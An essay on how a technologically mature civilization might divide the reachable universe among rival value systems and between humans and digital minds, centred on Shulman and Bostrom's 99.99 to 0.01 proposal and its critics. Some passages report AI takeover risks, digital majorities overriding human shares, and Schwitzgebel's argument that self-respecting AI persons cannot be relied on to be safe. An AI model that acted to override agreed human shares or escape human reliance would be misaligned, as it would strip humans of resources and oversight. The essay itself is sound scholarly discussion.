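# Dividing Future Resources Among Plural Goods and Rival Value Systems

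## What would be divided, and among whom

Proposals to divide future resources, which come from moral philosophy and the study of humanity's long-term prospects, concern a civilization that can settle other galaxies and use much of what it finds there. In many visions of such a future, all resources go toward producing as much as possible of one good. Under a division, part would go to one good and part to another, or several groups with different values would each receive a share to use as they see fit.

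Writers on the subject usually assume technological maturity, a state in which a civilization has developed nearly every technology that physics permits. This simplifies the problem because know-how is no longer scarce, and only matter, energy and time are left to divide.

### The reachable universe

The accelerating expansion of space limits how much there is to divide. Beyond a certain distance, even light that leaves Earth today will never arrive. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that the region within it contains about 20 billion galaxies, between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and a total mass-energy of around 10⁵³ kilograms. An equal split among ten billion people would give each person about two galaxies.

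The usable amount is much smaller, though nobody knows by how much. About 69% of the total is dark energy, which no known method can tap. Of the matter, some 98% is either dark matter or gas so thin that collecting it may be impossible. Excluding these leaves a little under 10⁵¹ kilograms. The volume within reach also grows with the cube of the distance travelled, so ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. All of these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy keeps a constant density, and Ord warns that they may be wrong if that model is.

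Time is also a resource, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, a given store of energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation as it could today, though Ord treats this as an upper bound because the hardware might not work at such temperatures. If anything like this holds, an owner would get far more out of a galaxy by waiting.

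Waiting also loses resources, because about three galaxies move out of reach every year. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, counted the happy lives that such resources could have supported as a real loss, but concluded that utilitarians should care more about settling space safely than about settling it soon. The proportion lost is roughly one part in five billion a year, or about 2% after 100 million years. A civilization could therefore debate a division for a very long time and lose almost nothing, but it may not have that long. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, expects the first wave of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and thinks the wave could begin within years or decades if AI sets off explosive industrial growth.

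A share is the fraction of all usable resources that one group controls or that goes to one good. Working in fractions avoids some of the uncertainty about the total, because a share can be stated without knowing whether the total is 10⁵¹ kilograms or a thousandth of that. But whether one part in ten thousand is enough for somebody's purposes can depend on the absolute amount.

### One thing, everywhere

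The proposals respond to a simple argument. Suppose that value adds up across space, so that what happens in one galaxy contributes the same amount whatever happens in the others. Then some arrangement of matter yields more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as the resources allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who set out this argument, leave open what the arrangement would be. It might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

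The standard example is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, introduced the word in a 2012 essay. The broader term "utilitronium" can also cover anything else considered ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences. In an online answer that Pablo Stafforini reproduces, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It might first turn matter into the best possible computer and then run euphoric digital minds on it, until it had filled the universe with them.

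This line of reasoning is so demanding for two reasons. The first is scale. On a view of this kind, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The second is that the best use of resources may be far better than nearly every alternative, so a universe full of free and happy people might still fall far short. For the second claim, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, among other things, a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half rated the first at least twice as intense as the second. The survey is weak evidence about minds nobody has yet designed, because it records how people remember and rate their own lives. Their more general argument, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that matter has so many possible uses that it would be surprising if many of them came close to the best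 one.

Humans do badly in this future, because a human brain is an inefficient way to make pleasure and an AI that maximized pleasure would probably have no use for one. Bostrom's suggested response in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted by Haggstrom (2014), is to let hedonium take almost the whole accessible universe except a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans. On the figures above, the preserve would reduce the hedonist's share by one part in 20 billion. Later writers have developed the idea with a larger human share of 0.01%.

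### Three different problems

A division like this can answer at least three questions, and it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing.

A single person may value more than one thing. In the usual contrast between theories of well-being, hedonism is monistic because it holds that only pleasure is good for people in itself, while objective list views are pluralist because they add such things as knowledge or friendship (Pummer 2017). Pluralism alone does not lead to a division, because a pluralist could work out the one life that combines pleasure, knowledge and friendship in the best proportions and copy it everywhere. To want a varied universe, a pluralist must also think that a life loses value when it is repeated.

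MacAskill defends that further step in *The Saturation View* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought and based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with equally many people. In Variety, everyone leads a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but two principles common to most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person is an improvement by the Pareto principle, since some people gain and nobody loses. The resulting world has exactly the same levels of well-being as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by the principle of anonymity, which ignores who has which level. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by denying that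 levels of well-being are all the information that matters. On his theory, a good experience adds less value the more experiences of nearly the same kind there are.

MacAskill's supporting arguments appeal to judgements people already make. Most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would not choose to spend it all reliving one perfect moment, even if they could never get bored. The first casting of a great sculpture seems to matter more than its thousandth replica. Neither argument will persuade someone who does not share the judgement behind it, and MacAskill grants in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that a number of people think Homogeneity is the best future.

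Resources can be divided among several camps with different values, even if nobody values variety. A value system ranks possible futures and measures how much better one is than another. A camp is the people or other agents who hold one value system and bargain or receive a share on its behalf. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority with common-sense values and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. The majority takes the Milky Way and makes a pleasant, free and peaceful society there, while the utilitarians take every other galaxy. Each camp gets nearly the best future it could hope for, though each may think the other's use of its share is nearly pointless.

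A single agent who is unsure which values are right might divide resources as a hedge. For example, someone who gives hedonism a 70% chance of being correct might devote some resources to other values in case it is wrong. MacAskill considers whether hedging might explain away the preference for Variety. Perhaps people who like a diverse future are only hedging, and the correct theory would assign no value to diversity. He thinks hedging accounts for only part of the preference.

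The same division of resources can address all three problems. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2020 draft, Shulman and Bostrom favour a future that gives nearly everything to digital minds and a small remainder to humans. They give four reasons: guarding against moral error, reflecting moral pluralism, taking account of game theory, and realpolitik. Guarding against moral error is a way for an uncertain agent to hedge. Game theory and realpolitik concern camps that could fight or obstruct one another. "Pluralism" might mean either that many goods matter or that many people's views deserve a hearing.

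The reason for dividing resources matters if circumstances change. If a conclusive argument for hedonism turned up, an agent who had divided resources out of uncertainty would no longer need to hedge and could give everything to hedonium. A treaty between camps would still bind, or at least the losing camp would still object if the hedonists broke it. A person who had valued variety for its own sake would have to conclude that this had been a mistake. Two parties who agree on the percentages today may therefore disagree about what would justify changing them.

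### What a share is worth

How attractive a camp finds a division depends on how much value its value system assigns to different amounts of resources. Calling one future half as good as another requires a scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse define one with gambles, so that a future is half as good as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and human extinction. Some moral outlooks do not fit this scale, such as those on which certain futures cannot be compared, and the arithmetic below does not apply to them.

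Suppose there are 100 units of resources and each camp cares only about what happens in its own share. For simplicity, a camp with no share gets a value of zero. The table shows, for three invented value systems, the value a camp gets as a percentage of what it could get from all 100 units.

| Units held | Linear value | Diminishing value | Satiable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 91% |
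| 10 | 10% | 32% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 71% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Linear value grows in proportion to resources, so half the units give half the value. Diminishing value grows by less with each further unit, and the numbers here treat it as the square root of resources. Satiable value is diminishing value that comes close to its maximum with a small share. The hedonist who wants as much hedonium as possible has a linear value system. People who want a good life for themselves and their communities probably have values closer to satiable.

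If a linear camp and a satiable camp toss a coin for all 100 units, each has an even chance of getting everything or nothing, which is worth 50% on its own scale. If they instead agree to give the linear camp 99 units and the satiable camp one, the outcome is worth 99% to the linear camp and 91% to the satiable camp. The agreement is a Pareto improvement on the toss, meaning that at least one party is better off and none is worse off, each judging by its own values.

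That verdict holds ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post, once the coin has landed, the winner holds everything and would lose by sharing, so the agreement is no longer a Pareto improvement. Two linear camps gain nothing from it even ex ante, since a coin toss and an equal split are both worth 50% to each. Any case for dividing resources between them has to rest on something else, such as fairness, the losses from fighting, or a use of resources that both value.

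The Pareto test favours the agreement over the coin toss, but it cannot rank a 99–1 split against a 50–50 one. Moving from 50–50 to 99–1, the linear camp gains 49 percentage points and the satiable camp loses about nine. Calling that an improvement requires comparing a point for one camp with a point for the other, and neither value system provides a way to do this. The same is true of any two splits that use up all the units, as long as each camp cares only about its own share.

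Using percentages is itself a choice to treat each camp's best outcome as equally large. Shulman and Bostrom point out that equalizing preferences this way could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

Something other than the Pareto test therefore has to pick the split, and the candidates are very different. Giving everyone alive at the time an equal share favours groups with many members. Letting whoever arrives first keep what they find favours those most willing and able to grab it. Bargaining favours the powerful, and Forethought notes that its results also depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. An agent uncertain about values relies on its degrees of belief in them, and someone who values variety has to judge how quickly repetition loses its worth. Each method weights the rival values, explicitly or implicitly, and some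 critics hold that every possible division does. Any method can therefore be examined by asking where the weights come in and who or what sets them.

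## Humans and digital minds: the 99.99 to 0.01 division

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom favour giving humans 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the other 99.99%. Digital minds run on computers and have experiences and desires of their own. On Ord's estimates of the reachable universe, the human share would be about two million galaxies. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would give each person between ten million and a billion stars.

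### Super-beneficiaries

The case for giving digital minds so much depends on the possibility of super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should make these sacrifices, which Nozick took as an objection to the theory. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could one day build such beings, and describe nine ways to do it.

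Some of the nine need little philosophical argument. Software is easy to copy, so a digital population could multiply as fast as the economy can supply hardware. A digital mind would probably cost less to keep at a given standard of living than a human, who needs food and housing. Electronic hardware also runs far faster than nerve cells, so a digital mind might think fast enough to live through thousands of years in a single calendar year.

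Other ways for digital minds to have more well-being than humans depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that reduce human pleasures over time, and might also produce pleasures more intense than any a human brain can have. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to expect this. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating helps it reproduce nearly as much, so evolution selected more strongly for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure. If well-being is getting what one wants, designers could build a mind whose wants are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also give it superhumanly strong wants, though Shulman and Bostrom concede that comparing the strength of wants between minds is a problem. On objective list theories,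 digital minds could surpass humans in knowledge, virtue, friendship and achievement. Designers could also change the size of a mind, since it would be a coincidence if human-sized brains yielded the most well-being per unit of resources.

David Mathers (2022) lists eleven objections in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. He argues that easy copying doesn't show that digital minds would get more well-being out of each unit of resources than humans do, since a population may have a great deal of well-being in total just because it is large. He also finds little evidence in the original paper that digital minds would be cheaper to sustain, beyond the falling price of hardware. He suspects that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck on it, which would make its life worse on any theory on which a balance of goods matters.

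The crux seems to be how few resources a digital mind would need. Even the advantage of speed depends on this, because doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware. There is some reason to expect minds that need few resources at technological maturity, since a civilization with nearly every possible technology would not be limited to the kind of brain that evolution produced. It is much less clear that super-beneficiaries would come early. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked how much digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. Many participants doubted that such minds would exist by then, because they would require major breakthroughs and have little commercial use. The first digital minds to claim a share may therefore be more like humans than like utility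 monsters.

### The three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) humans get all resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get all resources;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, who values resources linearly, C is about 99.99% as good as B. The paper suggests that C may be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective. It concludes that making both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C looks attractive ex ante.

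The two scores show when each camp should accept this exchange, assuming that without an agreement one camp would end up with everything, and that each camp counts the other's victory as worth nothing. The human-centred camp should prefer C unless its chance of winning is above 90%, and the utilitarians should prefer C unless theirs is above 99.99%. Both therefore prefer C whenever the humans' chance is between 0.01% and 90%. If the human score were 80%, this range would shrink only a little. With a human score of 1%, the humans would accept C only when their chance of winning was below 1%.

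Neither score reflects the digital minds' own point of view. A total utilitarian counts their well-being, but the digital minds might want something other than the largest total, and they might not accept utilitarians as their representatives.

### What a score of 90% assumes

Shulman and Bostrom base the human score on the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. Mathers objects that they do not explain how the figure follows from this wealth, and supposes they have diminishing returns in mind. Wealth alone cannot justify the score, because the score is a ratio. Having 0.01% might pay for a splendid life, but the score depends on how much better humans could do with 10,000 times as much.

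A logarithmic curve shows roughly how quickly returns would have to diminish. Let *s* be the human share of resources, from 0 to 1, and let its value be ln(1 + *ks*)/ln(1 + *k*), which is 0 for no resources and 1 for all of them. Below a share of about 1/*k*, value grows roughly in proportion to resources. Above it, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of value. Going from a share of 0.01% to the whole takes four tenfold increases. For a 0.01% share to provide 90% of the value, those four must add only 10%, so there must be about forty tenfold increases between 1/*k* and the whole, which makes *k* about 10⁴⁰. If *k* is 10²⁰, the same share provides 80% of the value.

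A *k* of 10⁴⁰ is less absurd than it looks because the reachable universe is very large. By Ord's figure of a little under 10⁵¹ kilograms of usable matter, one part in 10⁴⁰ is about 10¹¹ kilograms, or ten kilograms for each of ten billion people. A score of 90% requires returns to start diminishing when each person has about ten kilograms of matter and to keep diminishing at the same pace up to two galaxies each. On this curve, a mass equal to the Earth's would provide about a third of the best possible human future, and the Milky Way would provide about 74%. With *k* at 10²⁰, returns start to diminish only when humanity has about five times the mass of the Sun.

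The table shows what 0.01% of resources is worth on several curves, as a percentage of the value of having everything. The last two rows use the formula *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *h* is the share that provides half the maximum.

| Human-centred value | Value of a 0.01% share |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01% |
| Square root | 1% |
| Logarithmic, *k* = 10¹⁰ | 60% |
| Logarithmic, *k* = 10²⁰ | 80% |
| Logarithmic, *k* = 10⁴⁰ | 90% |
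| Levels off, half reached at one part in 90,000 | 90% |
| Levels off, half reached at one galaxy | over 99.9999% |

Policy C reaches 90% far more easily if value levels off than if it grows logarithmically. Someone could need 220,000 galaxies to get halfway to the best possible future and still score policy C at 90%. Most people's hopes for themselves and their descendants probably require much less, so the 90% figure is reasonable if human values are satiable. If returns to resources diminish more slowly, as with a square root, the figure is about ninety times too high.

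There is some reason to think human values might become less satiable. Mathers notes that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* raised the possibility that a future civilization would invent new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. Mathers sees no outright contradiction with the later paper, since Bostrom is tentative in both. Shulman and Bostrom's remarks on speed also support this possibility. A person who moved to a computer could spend wealth on thinking faster, and at first the gains in lived time would be close to proportional to the spending. Technology limits speed, so this demand would eventually level off too, unless the person also wanted copies of themselves.

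*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) does not treat 0.01% as a fixed entitlement either. It lists minimum human shares for which Bostrom and Shulman think there are plausible but progressively weaker cases. First, everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should get at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which for ten billion people adds up to 0.001%. Third, existing humanity should control a significant fraction, for example 10%. The last two shares differ by a factor of 10,000. If the human share rose from 0.01% to 10%, a total utilitarian would lose about ten percentage points, while a human-centred camp on the *k* = 10⁴⁰ curve would gain only 7.5.

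### Four reasons for the third policy

The four reasons that Shulman and Bostrom give for C differ in strength, and some of them may not last.

Hedging against moral error supports C only on some accounts of how to act under moral uncertainty. Suppose an agent multiplies the stakes on each theory by the chance that the theory is true. The stakes for super-beneficiaries are so large that the agent might give them everything, even while thinking this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility but find it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set something aside for existing humans, even if the agent thinks super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of it.

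Pluralism favours giving many outlooks some influence, and Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* explicitly includes religious ones. But pluralism does not single out 0.01% as the right amount. That figure comes from the idea that humans need little and utilitarians can use everything, so a camp's share depends mainly on how much it can use.

The game-theoretic reason depends on who has power. Contractarian theories, which derive moral rules from what parties would agree to, may entitle humans to a large share while humans are much stronger than digital minds, but that share would shrink as digital minds grew stronger. Shulman and Bostrom worry that settling claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to a party that wants to help the weak. Realpolitik has a similar weakness, because it gives a reason to make concessions to humans only while they can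 still obstruct the project.

### Keeping the human share

For this reason, the authors think it is easy to describe a future in which both populations do well, but harder to stop one from trampling the other later. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity perish when it was no longer useful. Ordinary principles of equal treatment might also be enough to deprive humans of their share, even if no one accepted utilitarianism.

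Basic income is a common proposal for a world in which AI takes over human jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund can pay ten billion people ten times what they need to survive. A million digital minds then appear with an equal claim to payment, and their number doubles every month. After 17 months there are about 131 billion of them, and an equal payment is too small to keep a human alive, though it may be ample for a digital mind. A fund ten times larger would delay this by only three months. Paying out wherever the money did the most good would be even worse for humans. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year.

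Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. Likewise, a state may pay humans more if they need more to survive. This is a good answer to the worry about equal payments, but it does not address the worry about numbers. If every digital mind is entitled to what it needs and there is no limit on how many can exist, every fund eventually runs out.

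The remaining option is to limit reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom ask what human societies would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that states would impose quotas or require parents to post a bond covering the child's needs. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for these humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

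Voting raises the same difficulty. If resources per head were equal under policy C, there would be 9,999 digital minds for every human, and more if digital minds lived on less. That majority could lawfully rewrite the tax and property rules that the human share depends on. In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. One suggestion in the earlier paper is that anyone who makes a duplicate must share a single vote with it.

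Splitting one vote among a person's copies protects elections from people who copy themselves to win, but it disadvantages the copies. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, describes a digital person, Shriya-1, who works as a scientist while her duplicate, Shriya-2, stays home with their newborn. Shriya-2 has her own life, and Schwitzgebel thinks she probably deserves half the money and the same legal protections. Without a vote she would not be Shriya-1's equal, but if every duplicate had a full vote, the system would be open to abuse. Giving each of them half a vote is a compromise, but it penalizes both for a duplication that perhaps only one of them chose.

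Discounting the votes of digital minds would do little to prevent this kind of abuse. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers giving an AI system a 15% vote if there is a 15% chance that it deserves the full rights of a person. Seven copies would then outvote one citizen, so three rounds of doubling would undo the discount. Other rights seem less dangerous to the division. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Digital minds with secure property might also have an interest in protecting property in general, including the human share.

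### Equal status and unequal treatment

Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the charge that any protection for humans is a new form of racial privilege. They propose two principles as a test. Substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Ontogeny non-discrimination holds that such beings have the same status however they came into existence.

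The principles are weaker than they sound. Mathers points out that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still deny that computers have any interests. The principles also grant equal status, which still allows different treatment. For example, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin would not, in order to discourage such copying. They add that the principles may need to be limited to keep the social framework politically feasible.

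That last concession could excuse almost anything, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give a more principled argument for separating status from treatment. In *Artificial Persons*, they argue that an AI system could be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, without being conscious, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They reject extending human rights to such persons unchanged. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time and in what it takes for them to continue existing, so their claims would be genuine but different in content. This view supports special rules about copying, but it does not obviously support reserving two million galaxies for humans.

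A human who moves to a computer is a hard case for this division. If the copy has the same functionality and experience as the biological original, both principles give it the same status, so it seems to belong on the human side. But it can now think faster, live on fewer resources and duplicate itself. If such people count as humans, they could multiply and use up the human share. If they don't, humans would lose their claim to that share by moving to a computer, which is one of the most promising ways to improve their lives. The principles don't settle which option is right, so the division needs a separate rule about who counts as human.

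### Designing minds that agree

Shulman and Bostrom's main practical suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that live very well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. The human share would then be safe because most voters would support it. Shulman and Bostrom compare this support to the common view that societies may protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

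Many people object when parents want to fix a child's character by genetic engineering, and engineering the preferences of a whole electorate looks worse. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the cases differ in two ways. Parents can leave a child's natural character alone, but a programmer has to give a machine some set of goals and might as well choose one with good consequences. An engineered child might also suffer because the implanted inclination conflicts with others. A digital mind could be more unified, or could have a preference for respecting the original human population that is too light to interfere much with the rest of its life.

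Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, rejects this kind of design for any AI with moral standing similar to a human's, even if the AI is happy. He calls a system "safe" if humans can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. He argues that a person with proper self-respect cannot be relied on in this way, because they will sometimes put their own interests first.

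This objection is strongest against minds that would give up nearly everything for humans. Under Policy C, digital minds would forgo only one ten-thousandth of all resources. Many self-respecting people accept that others own things that they themselves could use better. But Schwitzgebel's argument still applies to the reliability of the arrangement. Humans cannot be certain of keeping their share if the digital majority is free to reconsider, and without that freedom the majority's support looks less like consent.

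Another problem with engineered agreement is that it would work equally well for any division. Designers who could create voters content with 99.99% could also create voters content with 1%, and both electorates would endorse their constitution. Their endorsement therefore cannot show that 99.99 to 0.01 is fair. Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious about consent in their later *Propositions*. They still hold that giving AIs specific motivations is not generally wrong, but they deny that informed consent reliably protects an AI when somebody has engineered the consent. They also oppose creating minds that would probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would approve of their own existence. Under those limits, good lives for digital minds have to be secured independently of their agreement, which can only add to the case for a division.

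### Whether to create them

The difficulties of sharing would not arise if super-beneficiaries never existed. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) argues for avoiding a closely related kind of being, "post-persons", whose interests count for more than those of ordinary persons because their moral status is higher. He expects ordinary persons to lose even though he assumes that post-persons would behave with perfect justice.

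Agar argues by analogy that post-persons might be justified in sacrificing humans for significant benefits to themselves. People already think it permissible to sacrifice beings of lower status for significant benefits to beings of higher status, as when researchers perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar does not expect post-persons to compensate humans adequately. Doctors would not give an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease to a monkey until they had treated every human patient, even though monkeys had suffered for its development. He concludes that, since nobody has an obligation to create post-persons, it is better not to create their needs.

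Agar allows one exception, a super-abundance large enough to satisfy the interests of both groups at once. Astronomical wealth would not be enough by itself to create this, although Policy C seems to promise it. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds multiply until they are living at subsistence level, their claims for support become effectively insatiable. The exception would apply only if something limited the number of digital minds or what they could claim, so the human share again depends on controlling reproduction.

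Douglas's reply, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), questions the analogy. Humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is a world where humans treated animals only as morality allows, and it is unclear that animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans. This criticism is fair and makes the expected harm much less certain.

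Douglas also argues that the value of the new lives might outweigh the harm to humans. He imagines a world with animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who can add persons at some cost to the animals. It is not clear that adding them would be wrong. The example makes Agar's prohibition harder to defend. But if rich new lives can justify creating beings at human expense, similar reasoning might justify giving those beings the 0.01% left to humans.

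Another defence of Agar's position denies that there is any moral reason to create happy beings. Shulman and Bostrom reply that caring only about existing people would also give no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers objects that someone could hold that creating happy people is neutral and still think it better that whoever does live in the future lives well. So refusing to create super-beneficiaries remains a coherent position, though it gives up what total utilitarians regard as nearly all the value of the future.

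### A theory on which humans keep a share

All the defences so far protect humans by supplementing the theory of value with something else, such as a promise, a constitution or uncertainty. In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*), Hong (2024) instead looks for a theory on which the best world contains humans even when super-beneficiaries are available. He wants it to count only well-being, so that people who care about nothing else would have a reason to keep humanity.

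Standard theories do not explain why replacing all humans with digital minds would be worse. Suppose the resources that support one happy human are used instead to support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Total and average well-being both rise. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, also counts this as an improvement, since the newcomers are all better off than the human was. On these theories, each further replacement improves the world, until no humans are left. Views on which a world is better only if it is better for somebody avoid this conclusion, but only by treating the worlds as incomparable, so they do not imply that replacing humanity would be worse.

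Hong's solution is to apply diminishing returns to each group's total well-being. The value of a world is *g*(*S*) + *g*(*H*), where *S* is the total well-being of super-beneficiaries, *H* is the total well-being of humans, and *g* grows more slowly as its input increases. Once super-beneficiaries have an enormous total, a little more well-being for humans adds more value than a lot more for super-beneficiaries. If *g* is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, which Hong notes matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

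The match is not evidence for the figure, because with a square root the ratio between the shares always equals the ratio between the efficiencies. Super-beneficiaries a million times as efficient as humans would leave humans with 0.0001%. If *g* is a logarithm, the best division is half each, whatever the efficiencies. The human share therefore depends almost entirely on *g*, and Hong uses the square root because it is simple. The result also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Hong thinks that groups matter when membership helps explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but he does not offer a full theory.

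If it could be made precise, Hong's view would add a reason to honour the human share ex post. A total utilitarian who agreed to policy C would regret the 0.01% after winning, whereas someone who held Hong's view would still endorse it. To avoid rewarding the creation of new groups, Hong treats worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. This gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but if they did exist, it would be worse for humanity to disappear, because the human group already exists. It also implies that creating a new group through oppression makes the world neither better nor worse, a consequence Hong admits is unsavoury.

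Hong starts from the fixed judgment that sacrificing all of humanity to super-beneficiaries is wrong, then looks for a theory that fits it. A total utilitarian who does not share that judgment could follow every step of the calculation and still want the super-beneficiaries to get the last 0.01% too.

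## When a small share is nearly enough, and when it is not

The 99.99 to 0.01 division seems to require little sacrifice because only one of the two parties has a use for nearly everything. A division of the whole reachable universe might involve thousands of camps, several of which might want as much as they can get.

### Adding up the fractions

Suppose that *n* camps divide all resources, that their shares add up to 1, and that each camp cares only about what happens in its own share. A linear camp with share *s* reaches the fraction *s* of its ideal, a future in which it has everything. So if every camp is linear, the fractions add up to 1 however the camps divide the resources. A hundred linear camps with equal shares reach 1% each. Bargaining, voting or a fairer rule can only move fractions from one camp to another. A lottery for the whole universe does no better, as with two linear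 camps tossing a coin.

This limit does not apply to satiable camps. On the logarithmic curve with *k* = 10⁴⁰, every tenfold cut in resources lowers a camp's value by 2.5 percentage points. A threefold cut lowers it by about half as much, so three camps that split the resources equally each reach about 98.8% of the value they would get from all of them. The table compares several sets of three camps, using this curve for the satiable ones and a square root for those with diminishing value.

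| Three camps | Division | Fraction of its ideal that each reaches | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linear | a third each | 33.3% each | 100% |
| All linear | 90, 9 and 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 100% |
| All diminishing | a third each | 57.7% each | 173% |
| All satiable | a third each | 98.8% each | 296% |
| One linear, two satiable | 98, 1 and 1 | 98%, 95%, 95% | 288% |
| Two linear, one satiable | 49.5, 49.5 and 1 | 49.5%, 49.5%, 95% | 194% |

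The sums only keep count, since points for different camps are still not comparable.

Adding satiable camps lowers each camp's value only slightly. On the same curve, a thousand equal camps reach 92.5% each and a million reach 85%. Even if ten billion people each formed a separate camp, each would reach 75%. Division loses much more value when returns diminish without satiation. A thousand equal camps with square-root value reach only about 3% each.

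Adding a single linear camp also causes little loss, because it can take what the others hardly need. If it leaves each of a thousand satiable camps one ten-millionth of the resources, each satiable camp reaches 82.5% of its ideal and the linear camp keeps 99.99% of the resources. Division therefore causes little loss when at most one camp is linear. With two linear camps, the fractions of their ideals that they reach add up to at most 1, so if they are equally strong, each loses about half of its ideal.

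These sums depend on the number of rival linear value systems, not the number of people. A billion hedonists who agree about hedonium are one camp, because each of them values every galaxy of it. Rival linear camps can reach a sum above 1 if they value different kinds of resources or find a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores high for both.

A future that achieves only a small fraction of the ideal may still be wonderful. In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one sounds barren but need not be. Today's world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joys would be just as real.

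### Which value systems are hard to satisfy

In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort value systems by how hard they are to satisfy. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. They ask how likely such a future is if humanity survives but tries no harder than it does today to bring about the best outcome. A value system is "easygoing" if mostly-great futures are common by its standards, and "fussy" if they are rare (for example, with a probability below 1%).

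Whether a small share is nearly enough depends mainly on whether value has an upper limit. Among unbounded value systems, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on linear ones, which are fussy because they require most of the reachable resources to be put to almost exactly the right use. They set aside systems on which value grows faster than resources, because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside unbounded systems with diminishing returns, which they think share most of the problems of both linear and bounded ones.

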